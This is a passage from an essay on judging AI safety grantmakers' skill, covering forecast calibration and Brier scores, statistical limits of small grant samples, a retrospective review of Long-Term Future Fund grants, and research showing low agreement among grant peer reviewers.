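The 0.250 measures how uncertain the events were. The 0.037, which Prieto calculated, is the resolution, or how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. It could have been as high as 0.25. The remaining 0.004 is the penalty for poor calibration. Staff therefore had far more to gain from getting better at telling likely successes from likely failures than from improving their calibration, which was already almost perfect.

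Muehlhauser's plausible explanation is that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know but need evidence about the particular case to achieve good resolution, and staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. The low score may therefore reflect how little time they spent on forecasting more than it reflects their judgment. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored a similar 0.21, though on different questions and with the chance to revise their answers.

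The scoring method probably makes the staff's predictions look more accurate than they were. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and could unconsciously choose easy events to predict or interpret ambiguous results generously. They had left nearly half of the predictions that were due unscored, and these may differ from the rest. Some predictions also depended on the forecaster's own later choices, such as one that gave an 80% chance that the funder would want to renew a grant. A funder could fix much of this by having a colleague score the results and by asking the same few questions about every grant.

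Forecasts are still useful to a trainee's manager. If a trainee writes that a project "seems likely" to succeed, the manager can't tell whether that means 55% or 90%. If the trainee writes down a number, the two of them can argue about it before the grant, and a year later they can check what the trainee expected instead of relying on memory.

### Six successes out of ten

Suppose a grantmaker gives each of ten grants a 70% chance of meeting its main milestone, and six do. The grantmaker expected seven, so a manager might suspect mild overconfidence.

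If the grantmaker was exactly right about the 70% and the results are independent, the chance of six or fewer successes is 35%. The chance of exactly six depends on the true success rate as follows:

| True chance of success for each grant | Chance of exactly six successes in ten |
|---|---|
| 40% | 11% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 90% | 1% |

Six successes are about as likely from a grantmaker whose projects succeed 50% of the time as from one whose projects succeed 70% of the time, so the result gives the manager no reason to favor either rate. The method Prieto used for the calibration chart, which treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand, gives a 90% interval of about 35% to 80% for the true rate.

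The Brier score is no more useful. It is (6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.25, the same as someone would get by always predicting 50%. With one more success it would have been 0.21, slightly better than Open Philanthropy's average. A single late hire or delayed paper could account for that difference.

The more grantmakers a funder compares, the more likely it is that some will have very good or very bad records by luck alone. If 50 equally good grantmakers each made ten grants, and each grant had a 70% chance of success, then on average seven or eight grantmakers would have nine or ten successes, and another seven or eight would have five or fewer. A funder that promoted the first group and dismissed the second would be rewarding and punishing them for luck.

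If a grantmaker predicts a 70% success rate and the true rate is 50%, a manager needs about 35 independent results to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a grantmaker whose prediction was right. If the true rate is 60%, the manager needs about 135 results, which would take more than 13 years at ten grants a year. Open Philanthropy's investigators usually made three to eight predictions per write-up, which provides more results per grant, but predictions about the same grant tend to fail together. For example, if the founder quits in the second month, the hiring target, the report and the conference will probably all be late.

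Forecast scores can therefore reveal problems in a large team sooner than they can identify its best members. They can also show extreme cases. If only two of the ten projects had succeeded, the manager would have good reason to ask questions, because the chance of two or fewer successes is less than 0.2% when the true success rate is 70%.

### Accurate forecasts about the wrong grants

Even with thousands of results, a funder could still reward the wrong people. Consider two perfectly calibrated grantmakers, each with ten grants of the same size:

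| | Forecast for each grant | Successes | Brier score | Value added per success | Total value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious grantmaker | 90% chance of a report on time | 9 | 0.09 | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Ambitious grantmaker | 20% chance of a lasting new organization | 2 | 0.16 | $5 million | $10 million |

The cautious grantmaker has the better score but achieves less than a fifth as much. The numbers are invented, but funders that want ambitious projects should expect this problem whenever they judge people by their forecasts.

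The scores also leave out every grant that a person didn't make. If the cautious grantmaker turned down a proposal that would have been worth $20 million, the Brier score would still be 0.09. Open Philanthropy entered predictions in its database only after it approved a grant, so its calibration charts couldn't show whether an investigator had missed something better. Missed opportunities are even harder to spot in active grantmaking, because they may be organizations that nobody proposed.

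Funders could record forecasts for the proposals they narrowly reject, then check two years later how the projects turned out. The projects that found money elsewhere would be the most informative. If several became important organizations, the funder would know that its grantmaker was too strict or had misunderstood an area. If most failed, that would support the rejections, although some might have failed because the other funder gave them a smaller grant.

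### Reviewing old grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out what had become of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, at least two years after the fund made them. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee, aiming to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

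| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six with little information all did too, the figure would be 74%. Those six account for more than a third of the money, so the review can't show whether the fund mostly succeeded. Sempere at first took a lack of public results as a bad sign. When he followed up some cases, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

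One of the clearest successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. But the videos were presumably meant to bring in researchers or change how people think about AI, and Sempere acknowledged that this effect was uncertain and hard to measure. He relied partly on the organizer's own account to evaluate a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow. A more thorough reviewer could have interviewed grantees and their colleagues, but that would have taken much more time.

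Another weakness of the review is that Sempere decided what counted as "expected" after the grants had ended, so knowing the results could have influenced him. Written forecasts would have addressed this. The best arrangement would combine the two methods, with the grantmaker stating the expectation in advance and someone else judging what happened.

Sempere found that people with experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better. A new grantmaker could use that finding immediately, though a fund that followed it too strictly would stop funding people who are new to the work. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done a review like his.

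He showed the individual evaluations to some of the fund's current managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful, but he didn't publish them. He worried about hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and about damaging someone's reputation by making a mistake. These are good reasons for discretion, but keeping evaluations private leaves new grantmakers with little to study. Ebenezer Dukakis, who criticized Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, thought the funder should reflect publicly on what went wrong. Large grants to organizations are probably the best ones to review publicly first, since frank criticism would harm a company less than it would harm a student with a $20,000 stipend.

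### How often expert reviewers agree

If results are slow and ambiguous, a funder might instead ask a second expert whether a grantmaker's decision was sound. This works only if experts tend to agree on what makes a good proposal. The best evidence on whether they do comes from scientific funders.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications, with several reviewers on each. The reviewers did not agree on the applications' quality, either in their scores or in their written criticisms, or on how many weaknesses should lead to a given score. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

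The experiment was a harder test than it sounds, because the NIH had funded all 25 applications. Some had won funding at the first attempt and the others after revision (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). The reviewers therefore had to tell excellent proposals from good ones.

*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed how much the range of application quality affects estimates of inter-rater reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Pier and colleagues' data gave an estimate of 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Erosheva and colleagues got estimates above 0.6 from two sets of applications that covered the full range of quality, including 2,076 from the NIH. When they kept only the best applications, estimates of zero became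 quite likely. Studies of hiring tests have the same problem.

Reviewers seem to be much better at recognizing weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether to fund a poorer application, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Chance may explain some of this gap, since two people who each reject most applications will often reject the same one. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

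*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of grant review, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was between 0.18 and 0.29. Assuming normally distributed scores, two such reviewers who each sorted applications into a better and a worse half would agree on an application's half about 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

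Reviewers whom the funders had chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did. Funders may have sent them the more difficult applications, so expertise isn't necessarily the cause. But a funder that asks two interpretability researchers about an interpretability project shouldn't assume that they will agree. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from lasting differences between reviewers, so removing the reviewers who disagreed most with their colleagues wouldn't have improved agreement much.

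More opinions do help. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, the average score of two reviewers has a reliability of 0.33, and that of three has 0.43. A funder would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly consider good. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that three of the Norwegian funders would need 8, 9 and 14. No AI safety funder could spare that many experts for each grant.

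### What this means for recognizing good judgment

Funders say that they can recognize people with unusually good judgment and that few applicants have it. Low agreement among reviewers doesn't disprove this, because one reviewer may be right when the others are wrong, but a hiring manager can't establish who is right by asking a respected colleague. On standard statistical assumptions, the correlation between an average reviewer's scores and the true quality of proposals can't exceed the square root of their reliability. For the Norwegian funders, that limit is 0.42 to 0.54.

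Agreement within a team is also weaker evidence that a decision is right than it seems. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) compared scores from several simulated panels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another without moving closer to the conclusions of other panels. When a funder's staff all admire the same candidate or research agenda, this effect may be the reason.

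Unlike someone reviewing only on paper, a grantmaker can call references, question a founder for several hours and change the project. The extra information might produce much better agreement, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI safety grants.

Rankings matter less when money is plentiful. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, NIH scores identify the top 2% of grants but predict almost nothing about those ranked between 2% and 20%, where the agency's funding cutoff usually falls. A funder that can afford to support half of its applicants mainly needs to identify the weak and harmful ones, which reviewers are better at. If AI safety funders have as much money as they say, they could presumably trust more people to evaluate ordinary applications. This evidence is much less reassuring about active grantmaking, in which someone chooses a single project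 and founder without a pool of proposals to compare.

A second opinion is more useful if the reviewer writes it before talking to the grantmaker or seeing the recommendation. Checking 20 randomly chosen grants, just under a tenth of Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025, would take colleagues or outside experts 200 hours at ten hours per grant, or about five weeks of one person's time. The sample should also include some rejections. When the reviewer and grantmaker disagree, they could talk to find out whether one knew a fact the other didn't or whether they wanted different things. Trainees would learn more from that conversation than from a score.

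Pier's team also suggested a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder chooses among the rest at random. This would give a funder a rare chance to test its grantmakers. Suppose a grantmaker ranks 40 borderline proposals, the funder supports 20 of them at random, and someone else checks all 40 two years later. Since the ranking didn't affect who got the money, the funder could see whether the projects the grantmaker preferred did better. It could also see how many of the unfunded 20 went ahead anyway. With only 20 funded projects, the funder couldn't tell a link between ranking and results from chance unless the link was strong, so it would have to repeat the exercise several times before it could say much about any one grantmaker.
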